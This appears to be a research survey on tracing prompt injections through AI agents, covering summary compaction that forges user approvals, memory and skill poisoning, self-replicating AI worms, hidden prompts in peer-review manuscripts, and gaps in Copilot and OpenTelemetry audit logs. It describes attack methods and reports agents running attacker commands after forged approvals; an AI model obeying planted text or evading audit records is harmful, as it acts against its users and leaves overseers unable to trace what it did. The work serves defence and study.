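In a separate test with pi's summarising instructions, the approval passed as the user's in 87% of trials with the imitation label and 6% without it. Dabirsiaghi also summarised 54 conversations five times in a row, and a planted claim that got into the first summary was still in the last. With pi's instructions, no summary in any round preserved the claim's real source.

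Compaction can also produce false records without an attacker. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes how Claude Code, another coding agent, recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, which later sessions treated as fact.

### A false approval is not yet an action

A summary can contain a false approval without the agent acting on it, and Dabirsiaghi measured the two separately. The most realistic test used the complete pi program, with a scripted user and a setup guide on a web server. The guide was the same in every session except for one line planted in the poisoned ones. After compaction, the agent ran the attacker's command in three of six poisoned sessions and none of five clean ones. In a sixth clean session, it ran the command before any compaction.

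These numbers are small. Even if the planted line had made no difference, all three executions would have occurred in the poisoned sessions about 12% of the time. The summaries are better evidence because they show the false approval directly, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the false approval appeared in all three successful attacks.

In one of the recorded sessions, the agent fetched the guide, read the script that it recommended, refused to run the script and explained the risks to the user. The user then compacted the conversation. The new summary kept the agent's security concerns but added that the user had approved the script. When the user asked what was next, the agent ran it within two seconds. An investigator who had only the summary would conclude that the user had knowingly accepted the risk. Dabirsiaghi could show otherwise because pi had also saved a log of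 the full session to disk.

The agent ran the command less often in longer conversations. With pi's summaries, it ran the command in all five trials at about 26,000 tokens, but in two of five at both 112,000 and 263,000 tokens. With Opencode, Cline and Aider, tested in similarly full contexts, it ran the command in one trial of five each, so the usual range was 20–40%. With OpenHands, it did so in four of five, apparently because OpenHands shortens each message before summarising and so works with a much smaller conversation. The false approval reached pi's summary in every trial, even at about 908,000 tokens.

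The agent was less likely to run a script when the approval was one line in a long summary. Suspicion of the forgery does not explain the drop, because when Dabirsiaghi replaced the false approval with a real one from the user, the agent ran the command at the same rates, five times out of five at 26,000 tokens and two out of five at 263,000.

The gap was widest when the conversation included a thorough security review by the agent. In 30 such trials with a planted approval, 27 summaries attributed the approval to the user, but the agent ran the command only once. In a live session, an agent declined to run a harmful command "even though the bootstrap command was previously approved", treating an invented approval as fact. Nobody would investigate after a refusal, and the false approval would stay in the agent's memory for later sessions.

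### Repairing the summary

The software still has the user's real messages while it is compacting a conversation. Dabirsiaghi built a check that uses them after the model has written its summary. For each claim that the summary attributes to the user, the check measures whether the wording is closer to something the user wrote or to text from an untrusted source. If the untrusted text is closer, the check keeps the claim but marks it as unattributed.

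At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of the laundered claims and demoted 2% of the legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% but demoted 9%. A cruder version that required an exact match with the user's words caught nearly all the laundered claims, but because good summaries paraphrase, it also demoted 72–100% of legitimate content, which made it useless in practice. Telling the summarising model to ignore injected instructions stopped only about 13% of the laundering on a Claude model and 25% on a GPT model.

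The 77% is probably optimistic against a determined attacker. Dabirsiaghi wrote all the test attacks before designing the check, and an attacker could imitate the user's style to make planted text resemble the user's real messages. The figure for legitimate content comes from only four clean sessions.

A simpler repair is to have the software, before joining the messages, escape any speaker labels in outside text, altering them so they no longer work as labels. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce laundering to the rate in the trials without an imitation label, which was 6% with pi's instructions. Developers can also keep the speaker in a separate field throughout, as four of the nine agents already do.

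### Whether the fault is in the model or the software

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) places the weakness in the model. It argues that when text from several sources shares one context, a model cannot reliably determine which source a passage came from, and it cites Wallat and colleagues' work on unfaithful citations. Dabirsiaghi disagrees, at least for the five agents that join messages into one string, and calls the flaw "a serialization bug in harness code", meaning the software around the model. Once that software has made a real label and an imitation identical, even a perfect model cannot tell them apart. The evidence for those five agents is strong. When the same models read the same planted approval, they turned it into an apparent user instruction almost every time in those agents and never in the other group.

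That doesn't make separate fields a complete solution. Zero in 60 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and all 60 used the same kind of claim, a standing approval to run a command. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested a wider range of claims. They wrote pairs of correctly labeled conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from another source, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. Each of seven models then condensed the conversations into memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them based on widely used memory systems.

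In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave a claim more authority than its source allowed, for instance by recording an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. The other combination avoided this by leaving out every claim of this kind. On average, claims gained authority in 17.8% of cases, a figure that is low mainly because the models kept the claim in only 26.0% of cases. About two thirds of the claims they kept had gained authority.

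The average ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the instructions made a larger difference than the model. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, it gained authority in 55.8% of cases. When they also told the models to preserve who had said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure fell to 9.9%, with almost as many claims kept. So the models could usually track a source if the labels were correct and they were told to do so. Much of the laundering that Xu and colleagues measured may have occurred because their memory writer was not told to preserve this information.

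The remaining 9.9% is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. Zhan and colleagues also had a model pick the message that best supported each new memory. Ordinary software then labelled the memory with that message's speaker. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agents completed legitimate tasks as often as before. This works when the memory is written because the original conversation is still available.

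Investigators can trust a note that attributes something to the user only as much as they trust the software that produced it. If the agent joins messages into one string without escaping labels, the attribution is weak evidence that the user said anything. If it keeps speakers in separate fields, the attribution deserves more weight, but a model may still have recorded a suggestion as a decision. Neither design helps with Microsoft's summary buttons, because the planted text arrives as the user's message.

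### When notes become rules and skills

Besides keeping notes, some agents rewrite parts of themselves by turning experience into general rules or into skills, which are reusable procedures they can follow or run in later tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) surveys research on such systems. Each conversion is another write step at which the record of the text's source can be lost, and it gives the text more influence. A remark on a web page may become a note, then a rule for a whole class of tasks, and finally a procedure that sends emails.

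An injected instruction can also have more than one source. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which several harmless-looking fragments pass a filter separately and the summarising model joins them into one instruction. An investigator would not find that instruction in any single passage of the original material. In other attacks the text stays the same, but the software gives it a role with more authority when it rebuilds the context for a later step. Comparing the wording of the two versions would not reveal the attack, because only the apparent speaker has changed.

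Cleanup is also harder when memories don't record their sources. At the end of each of Motwani's simulations, the software retracted every document that had contained a planted item. Without source labels, 67–93% of the planted items that agents had saved remained in memory, because the notes did not record which document they came from. With labels, none remained. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate memories were also removed, but it may have been a fair number, since the labels covered everything an agent wrote after reading an outside document in the same session.

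Agents that write their own skills can keep reproducing a planted behaviour after its source is removed. In Chen and colleagues' EVOMAL experiment, researchers put eight malicious skills into an agent's library. The agent based new skills on them, then based further skills on those. The researchers removed the original eight and let the agent continue. By the fifth round, an agent running on Qwen3 was still writing and storing skills with the planted pattern in 68% of tasks. The figure for Gemma4 was 29.4%, while agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal immediately. An investigator who examined the Qwen3 agent's library at that point would have found the planted pattern only in skills the agent had written itself.

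## How manipulated content spreads through people, documents and other AI systems

An agent's notes and skills stay in one system, where its owner can search them. But once someone copies a sentence out of that system, it can end up in emails, wikis and other companies' documents, usually with no record of where it came from.

### Six hand-overs

In the supplier case, the false claim is passed on six times between the supplier's page and the partner firm's document. The employee might paste the comparison into an email to the colleague, and someone at the manufacturer might later forward an answer from the wiki's chatbot to the partner.

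| Hand-over | What gets lost | Where it may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to comparison | Which of the 20 pages supplied the claim | The assistant's saved context, if there is one |
| Comparison to email | The chat, including the request and any links | The employee's chat history |
| Email to short version | The original wording and any caveats | The colleague's mailbox |
| Short version to wiki | Any sign that an AI system wrote it | The colleague's memory |
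| Wiki to chatbot answer | The wiki page's author, date and edit history | The wiki, if the answer links to the page |
| Chatbot answer to partner's document | Access to everything above | The manufacturer's systems |

The employee knows that an assistant wrote the pasted paragraph, and perhaps that they checked the prices but not the certificates, but the colleague knows only that the text came from the employee. If the colleague finds it clear and posts it, the wiki records the colleague as its author. Other staff may then assume that someone who knows about pumps has checked the claim, when the colleague checked only that it read well.

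The partner firm can't open the manufacturer's chat histories, mailboxes or wiki logs, so it has to ask. The manufacturer may refuse, or reply in good faith that an employee wrote the page.

As a rough calculation, suppose each hand-over has a 0.8 chance of leaving a usable record of its source, independently of the others. The probability that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Someone working backwards from the partner's document would get about three steps on average before a record was missing, which is only as far as the colleague's short version. For a 90% chance of a complete chain, each hand-over would need about a 98% chance of leaving a record.

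The 0.8 is invented, and the hand-overs are probably not independent. Records of hand-overs inside one company tend to be lost together, because one retention policy may delete all the chats and emails. If a single policy decided all six, the chain would survive with probability 0.8. But the last hand-over crosses a company boundary, so its record is probably much less likely to survive than the rest. If its probability is 0.2 and the other five stay at 0.8, the whole chain has about a 7% chance of surviving.

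When a record is missing, the investigator has to consider everything the document might have drawn on. If every document draws on five others and no two share a source, there are 5 candidates one step back, 25 at two steps, 125 at three and 625 at four. Checking all 625 at ten minutes each would take more than 100 hours. Knowing which source mattered at the first step would cut the number to 125. In practice, documents often share sources, so there are fewer to check.

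### Two documents with one hidden ancestor

Two documents that repeat the same error from a shared source can also look like independent confirmation. The person at the partner firm might check the quotation against a trade newsletter and find the same claim there. If the newsletter's writer also used an assistant that read the supplier's page, the newsletter provides no independent evidence for the claim.

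Suppose a reader starts out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true, and thinks a document is four times as likely to make the claim if the claim is true as if it is false. One document raises the probability to 80%. A second, independent document would raise it to 94%. If both documents got the claim from the same page, the probability should stay at 80%, but a reader who can't see the common source has no reason to keep it there.

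Some people deliberately remove the signs of a common source. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The sites belonged to a pro-Russian influence campaign that used language models to rewrite existing articles. In one article, the operators accidentally published the model's checklist of the instructions it had followed. One instruction was not to mention other media, and the checklist listed references to the magazine *Le Point* and several other sources as removed.

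Nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a collection from the mainstream French press. A search for that much overlap would still have missed about 90% of the campaign's articles.

### When the instruction travels too

In the supplier case, only the false claim spreads, so no later document contains the injected instruction. A self-replicating prompt also makes the AI system copy the instruction into its output, so the next system that reads the output can follow the instruction too.

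*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration called RAGworm, which spread between AI email assistants through retrieval and forwarded messages. In such an attack, a poisoned email stays in a mailbox until the assistant retrieves it while drafting another message. The email contains an instruction that makes the assistant copy that instruction into the draft. The recipient's assistant then stores the new message and can later retrieve it and copy the instruction again.

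Researchers have since tried other routes. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites the Prompt Infection experiment, in which instructions passed directly from one model to another in a group of agents. The paper's own attack spreads between different agent products through saved files, which the agents later reload without anyone clicking anything. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested self-replicating prompts on agents running on five models, in a controlled copy of the agent program OpenClaw. The prompts may spread less easily in ordinary use because, as the paper notes, real channels carry a constant flow of other messages that would make the planted text less prominent, and some operators require approval for commands or limit which files an agent can change.

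The spread of such a prompt depends on the number of new assistants that read each copy, n, and the chance p that an assistant obeys it and passes it on. Each copy produces R = n × p further copies on average. If R is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after infecting an average total of 1/(1 − R) assistants, which is two when R is 0.5.

At the 1.6% rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured for planted web text, each copy would have to reach at least 63 new assistants to keep spreading. A prompt that an attacker has tuned for one company's assistant could succeed much more often, especially if all the staff use that assistant.

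There is little evidence on how often manipulated content spreads outside experiments. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents, treating spread between systems as one of seven stages in an attack. They report that 21 attacks reached at least four stages in their abstract, but 15 in their introduction. Neither figure shows how many attacks spread, since an attack can reach four stages without spreading.

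A self-replicating prompt is easier to trace than a false claim because each copy has to keep enough of the instruction to work. A security team can search mailboxes for a distinctive phrase and sort the matches by time. The earliest match probably shows where the prompt entered the company, although the sender may be another victim.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some researchers have hidden instructions in manuscripts sent for peer review. If a reviewer gives such a manuscript to a chatbot and submits the resulting review under their own name, the editor may receive a favourable review that doesn't contain the instruction.

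*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) lists 18 preprints (papers posted online before or during peer review) that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two combined such demands. The other three gave the model an outline of strengths to emphasise. An outline is more useful to an investigator than a demand for praise, because its specific points may reappear in the review, while general praise could have come from anyone.

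Hidden prompts also appear outside preprints. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports them in CVs, student theses, a book chapter and personal web pages. One of the theses contained a prompt apparently meant to interfere with AI summaries. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that someone representing themselves in a US lawsuit had put hidden prompts in court filings and responded to being caught by adding more.

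A case from November 2026 shows why an investigator needs to know which version of a paper a reviewer read. *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the research-misconduct investigator Nick Brown searched the PDF of a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found an instruction to give "a balanced but ultimately good review". The instruction was in a text box in one of the figures, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The journal version did not include the text box, so anyone who checked only that version would have found nothing.

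In the other case, the hidden prompt was still in the paper when it appeared in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies.

Like the counts of planted text on the web, these finds don't show how common the practice is or whether any reviewer's chatbot obeyed.

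### What the instructions do to a review

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models review 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences, each with and without an inserted instruction to give only a positive review. The instruction was at the top of the paper, in an altered font that made it look like a copyright notice to a person, while software extracting the text would get the instruction.

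The researchers then looked at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. With Gemini-3-Flash, the instruction raised between 63% and 69% of them to at least 8, depending on the conference. (The paper also gives an overall figure of 71%, which can't be an average of the three conference figures.) With GPT-5.4, it raised between 0.3% and 4.9%. An investigator who suspects a hidden instruction would therefore want to know which model the reviewer used, but reviews don't normally record that.

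An instruction hidden in a paper can matter only if a reviewer gives the paper to a model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for the 2024 ICLR conference were AI-assisted. If that rate applied independently to three reviewers, about 40% of papers would have at least one AI-assisted review, and about 7% would have two or more. "Assisted" can mean as little as polishing a paragraph of the review, so hidden text would have reached a model for a smaller share of papers.

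If two reviewers give the same manuscript to a chatbot, one sentence hidden in the text could make both reviews favourable, and the editor may think that two experts agree. The reviews could also agree without any hidden instruction, since studies in the same survey found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is still limited evidence of manipulation changing official decisions.

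An inflated AI review can also come from a paper with no hidden instructions. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording only the abstract, without changing the science, improved AI reviews. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time and raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points out of 10. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and the result is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. An investigator could check every version of the manuscript and find no injected instruction.

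### An injection that its authors could trace

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden instructions in 2026 to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI. For each submission, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to use both in its review. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

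The organisers acted only on reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. They found the phrases in 795 of these reviews, written by 506 people. The 795 made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Staff checked every match by hand, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just commenting on the hidden text. The organisers estimated the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

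All 795 reviews were submitted under a human name and contained phrases that resulted from planted text. If the reviewers read them before submitting, they either missed the phrases or saw nothing odd in them. A person's approval of a text is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote it, or that the person approving it would have noticed an injection's effect.

The organisers could trace those reviews because they had chosen unusual phrases and kept a record of which paper had which pair. An author who hides a request for praise does neither. Many honest reviews praise a paper, so praise does little to distinguish the manipulated ones.

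A distinctive marker can also survive some rewriting. Wang and colleagues describe earlier tests of the method in which a randomly chosen citation appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. Such markers often remained after one paraphrase. In the supplier case, the claim about certification survived several rewrites for a similar reason. It was a specific fact that each writer thought worth keeping, but nobody had recorded that it came from the page.

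The ICML count is a minimum because models did not always follow the instruction, and a reviewer could remove the phrases or rewrite the text. Before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers expected to catch mainly people who uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer.

Another conference, NeurIPS, used hidden prompts for the same purpose in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted a paper to a Word document, which made its hidden prompt visible. Auer initially rejected the paper, wrongly thinking that its authors had planted the text, but withdrew the objection after finding prompts in a second paper. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her and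 in the conference's copy of her own.

Auer had the exact document and instruction but still identified the wrong culprit. Comparing the document with the file the authors uploaded would have revealed the error, but reviewers receive only the conference's copy.

### What the finished text can reveal

AI-text detectors, watermarks and content credentials can provide evidence of how a document was made, but they don't normally show what an AI system read while writing it.

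A detector estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a text. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS reports that the detector Pangram gave its maximum score to 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%). Wang and colleagues report that the share fell to 12.7% when the organisers analysed the papers in 100-word windows, so the result depends heavily on how the software divides the text. Even a perfect detector would flag the pump comparison whether or not the supplier's page contained an injection, because an assistant wrote it in both cases.

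A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's text as the model generates it. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as favoured before each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from that half. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If someone with the key counts 140 favoured tokens, the text almost certainly came from software using that key.

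A watermark's pattern depends on the key and the words of the output, so it doesn't identify the pages in the model's context. Rewriting also weakens the watermark. After the colleague's assistant shortens the comparison, any remaining watermark may come from that assistant. Icard and colleagues add that watermarking is unsuitable against hostile operators because it requires access to the model that generates the text. A propagandist who runs an open model can leave the watermark out.

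Content credentials are signed records attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. For example, a camera or editing program can record that an AI tool created an image or that someone cropped it. The camera or program signs this record together with a hash of the content, so anyone can later check who signed it and whether the file has changed.

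C2PA also allows a tool to list the inputs it used, which could in principle include web pages. But the tool has to make that list, and a list of all 20 pages wouldn't show which one caused the false claim. The record is also little use once someone copies a paragraph out of the file, as the employee did at the second hand-over. If the partner firm signed its own document, the signature would prove that the partner had issued it and make the false claim look more reliable.

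### Inferring the model behind a campaign

Icard and colleagues learned more from finished text than most investigators could, partly because they had thousands of articles from one campaign. They searched for leaked instructions and other traces of a language model, and found at least one trace on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the text included the model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. The researchers used a language model to find these traces and didn't check its accuracy against human labels, so the counts are approximate.

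They also tested a claim by the security company Recorded Future's Insikt Group that the campaign had used models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Their method relies on the observation that a model tends to make fewer changes when it rewrites AI-generated text than when it rewrites human text. They had seven models rewrite the campaign's articles and the mainstream articles, and scored each rewrite as

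similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

If the claim was right, the Llama models should have changed the campaign's articles less than the mainstream articles, and all three did. But so did Mistral, which showed the largest difference, and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the campaign's articles more.

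The result is consistent with the claim about Llama but doesn't identify Llama specifically, and Icard and colleagues suggest that Mistral models may also have been involved. The test can only compare models that the researchers thought to include, and each one took an average of 95.5 hours on a graphics processor. The two collections also differed in genre as well as in whether an AI system wrote them, since one was propaganda and the other was professional journalism.

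This kind of attribution identifies the model, which affects every text it writes, so the researchers could find a small difference by averaging over thousands of articles. An injection may affect only one sentence in one document, and the same model would have written the rest in much the same way without it. The manufacturer in the supplier case already knows which assistant its employee used. It needs to know which of 20 pages misled the assistant, and identifying the model doesn't help with that because it is the same for all 20.

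The leaked checklist is closer to what someone investigating an injection needs, because it contains actual instructions. But those instructions came from the campaign's own operators, so they weren't injected. An assistant could leak an injected instruction in the same way, perhaps by adding a note that it had called the supplier the only certified one "as requested". The investigator would then know that someone had asked for the claim, but would still need the saved context to tell whether the request came from the employee or from a web page.

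## What AI systems record about where text came from

The manufacturer can check the context only if its software saved it. A common logging standard leaves that text out by default, and the audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistants lists the files an assistant opened but not their contents.

### The records one step needs

For the step in which the assistant compared suppliers, an investigator would want six records.

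| Record | In the supplier case | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | The standing instructions, the request and the text of all 20 pages, in order, with the speaker of each message | Searching for planted text and rerunning the step without one page |
| Source content as fetched | What each web server sent, hidden text included, with the address and time | Showing what the page contained that day |
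| Model version and settings | The model's exact name, its temperature and the tools it could use | Rerunning the step under the same conditions |
| Memory reads and writes | Notes that the assistant loaded or saved | Finding an earlier session that planted the claim |
| Tool calls | Each search and page fetch, with its details and result | Finding the entry point |
| Output and later edits | The comparison as the assistant wrote it, and every later version | Separating the assistant's words from a person's changes |

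The fetched pages can contain evidence that the context lacks, even if the two look like duplicates. If the software stripped the supplier's page to plain text, only the original HTML shows that the site hid the instruction from human readers. Without the HTML, the supplier could claim the instruction was a clumsy slogan.

The model's version matters because providers replace their models, and a newer one may not repeat the mistake. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends similar records when a model steers a scientific computation, along with the state of any preprocessing. In the supplier case, the preprocessing would be the software that stripped the pages.

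The records also have to refer to one another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes a vocabulary for this called PROV. Its three classes are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or programs responsible). In PROV, the assistant's run is an activity that used 20 entities (the pages) and generated another (the comparison). Other links connect the run to the assistant, and the assistant to the employee it acted on behalf of. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that following the "acted on behalf of" links to their end reveals the whole chain of delegation, from a sub-agent back to a person. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the vocabulary to the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents.

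A PROV record of the comparison would still list all 20 pages as used. PROV has a "derived from" link that could tie the false sentence to the supplier's page, but someone has to discover that connection before recording it. Size is another problem. *Authorization Architectures* warns that dozens of tool calls, several sub-agents and retrieval over thousands of documents produce a graph that takes a lot of computation to search while the agent is working.

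### What logging software keeps by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. Its rules for AI systems, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, are still in development. They recommend recording the model's name, its temperature, the number of tokens it read and wrote, and the names of the tools it called. By default, they leave out the instructions, inputs and outputs. Recording the details and results of tool calls is also optional.

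A default record of the supplier comparison might therefore show only that a certain model read 40,000 tokens, wrote 500 and used a tool called "fetch". It would not include the web addresses, because default records omit the details of tool calls, although the manufacturer's network equipment might have logged them separately.

OpenTelemetry gives cost and privacy as reasons for these defaults. The cost depends on how the software saves the text. An agent sends its whole conversation to the model at every step, so a log that copies each input in full stores the early pages again and again. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final context has 100,000 tokens, but the log has

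2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

or about 25 times as many. Software can avoid this by saving each message once and referring to it afterwards. OpenTelemetry recommends a related arrangement for busy or sensitive systems, in which the text goes into separate storage with its own access rules and the log holds only a reference. It also allows developers to shorten long messages, which saves space but may cut off the part of a page that held the injection.

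Privacy problems are harder to solve with engineering. A full context can contain private emails, CVs and customer records, and anyone who can open the log can read them. Detailed records can also create work in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if a record shows Copilot opening a file, the other side may demand the file. A company that wants to trace an injection therefore has to keep material that its lawyers and privacy staff may have good reasons to delete.

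### What Copilot's audit log contains

Microsoft automatically logs conversations with its Copilot assistants for organisations that have auditing switched on. Each record lists the user, the time, the application and references to the files, emails or sites that Copilot accessed. It can also include the model and its version. The prompt and the answer appear only as identification numbers. According to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), an administrator can see from the record that a conversation happened and which files it touched, but not what was said.

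The wording of a chat may be stored outside the audit log. For agents that customers build themselves, Microsoft says a separate security tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text". Office 365 for IT Pros found Copilot's full responses, in encoded form, in compliance records in the user's mailbox. An investigator with the right permissions could match these records to the audit log and recover the answer and the list of files, but would still lack the files' contents as they were at the time.

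For each file or other resource, one field in the audit record shows whether Microsoft's software detected a "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for an indirect injection. An investigator could use a "true" value to identify a suspect document, but a "false" value doesn't rule out an injection, because an attack that evaded the detector would also be recorded as "false".

These records expire. Microsoft keeps logs of conversations with other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and only for customers who turn on a paid feature. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* gives a limit of 180 days for records of administrators' changes to Copilot agents, or 365 with a more expensive licence. If the employee made the pump comparison on 1 March and the manufacturer's log had a 180-day limit, the record would disappear at the end of August. The partner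 firm noticed the error "months later", so the record could easily have expired before anyone asked for it.

### A saved address is not a saved page

Even if the log contains the supplier's web address, an investigator can't tell from the address alone what text the assistant received. The page may have changed since, or the site may serve AI agents a different version, as the cases of expired listings and cloaking showed. The text can also vary with the visitor's country, language or login, and some pages load part of their text only after they open in a browser.

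References to internal documents have the same weakness. OpenTelemetry's optional record of a document search requires only an ID and a relevance score for each result. The fields Microsoft lists for a file in Copilot's log include its name, address and type, but no version number. If someone edited the file afterwards, an investigator would have to compare the time of the conversation with the file's edit history, if it has one.

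A hash of the page is easy to save, but the page can't be reconstructed from it. If the manufacturer had saved one and the supplier later handed over an old copy of the page, the hash would show whether that copy was identical to the original. A screenshot preserves what a person would have seen but leaves out the hidden text. The safest record is the server's full response together with the plain text that the software made from it.

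### The summary that left no trace

Even a well-designed log can fail to record an event. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing software that relied on Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log when he noticed that the log was unreliable. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that Copilot had opened it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, if the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still provided the summary, but the log entry did not mention the file.

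Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft's case page still listed the status as "reproducing". On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Its reason was that customers did not have to install anything. On 14 August, it told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers.

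The fix appears to work. Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot for a summary with no link or reference, and the new audit record listed the files. But the fix can't add entries to old logs, and customers who never heard about the flaw have no reason to distrust their logs. Korman found the flaw by accident, so ordinary requests could leave gaps too. Nobody has published an estimate of how many entries are missing.

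Korman also learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. If so, the gap existed for at least a year before the fix. Korman is the source for the account of how Microsoft handled the problem, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* is based on the same article.

The symptoms suggest that Copilot's log recorded a file when the answer linked to it rather than when Copilot opened it, though Microsoft has not confirmed this. If so, the log had the same weakness as Slack AI's references, because a document could shape the answer without being listed. Korman tested only requests typed by the user. If planted text could have made the same request, an injection could have kept its own document out of the log.

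When an investigation covers events before 18 August 2025, the Copilot log is good evidence that Copilot read the files it lists, but weak evidence that it didn't read others.

### Changes to agents that nobody could see

An investigator also needs to know how someone had set up the agent at the time, including who could use it and whether it kept a log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examined this in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building custom agents. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers changed a test agent's settings, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four kinds of change that Microsoft had documented as logged were missing:

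- changing how users sign in to the agent
- changing its conversation logging
- sharing it with other users
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off conversation logging and published it. They could then have questioned the agent anonymously from outside the company. Copilot's usual interaction records would not have included these conversations either, because they require a signed-in user.

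Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September. Microsoft rated them "important" and fixed them by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four changes appeared in the log. When Datadog retested in November, the changes to sign-in and to conversation logging no longer appeared reliably. Microsoft prepared another fix for January 2026, which helped only partly, and said on 2 March that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. When Datadog published its account on 10 March, those two changes were still appearing only some of the time.

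A log that records changes to conversation logging only some of the time can mislead an investigator, because an empty result looks like proof that nobody touched the setting. If it never recorded them, everyone would know to look elsewhere. The manufacturer could make a harmless change to a test agent and see whether it shows up, as Datadog did, but this would reveal little about whether the log captured such changes on a day six months ago.

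### Labels that stay with the data

A log is separate from the data it describes, so someone has to match the two up later. A taint label avoids this by staying attached to the data while an agent works. Software outside the model maintains the label, which marks the data as derived from an untrusted source. Xu and colleagues built a gate between memory and action that applies the same principle to saved notes.

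Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft design called FIDES. In its simplest form there are two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. With S for the instruction, C1 to Cn for the source texts and Y for the output, as before, the rule is

label(Y) = label(S) ⊔ label(C1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(Cn)

The symbol ⊔, read "join", gives U if any of its inputs is U. The rule ignores the texts' content because the software cannot determine which of them the model relied on.

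Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague.

1. The software labels the user's request T.
2. The agent fetches the emails. The software labels them U, because anyone can send an email.
3. The emails enter the context, which becomes U.
4. The model proposes to send a message, and the proposal inherits U.
5. The software's policy allows sending only when the decision to send is T, so it blocks the call.

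This keeps an email from hijacking the agent, but the agent can no longer do what the user asked. FIDES avoids this problem by hiding the emails from the planning model. The software puts them in a variable, a named container, and the planning model receives only the name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary into another variable. The planning model then instructs the software to send the contents of that variable. The decision to send and the choice of recipient are still T, and only the body of the message is U.

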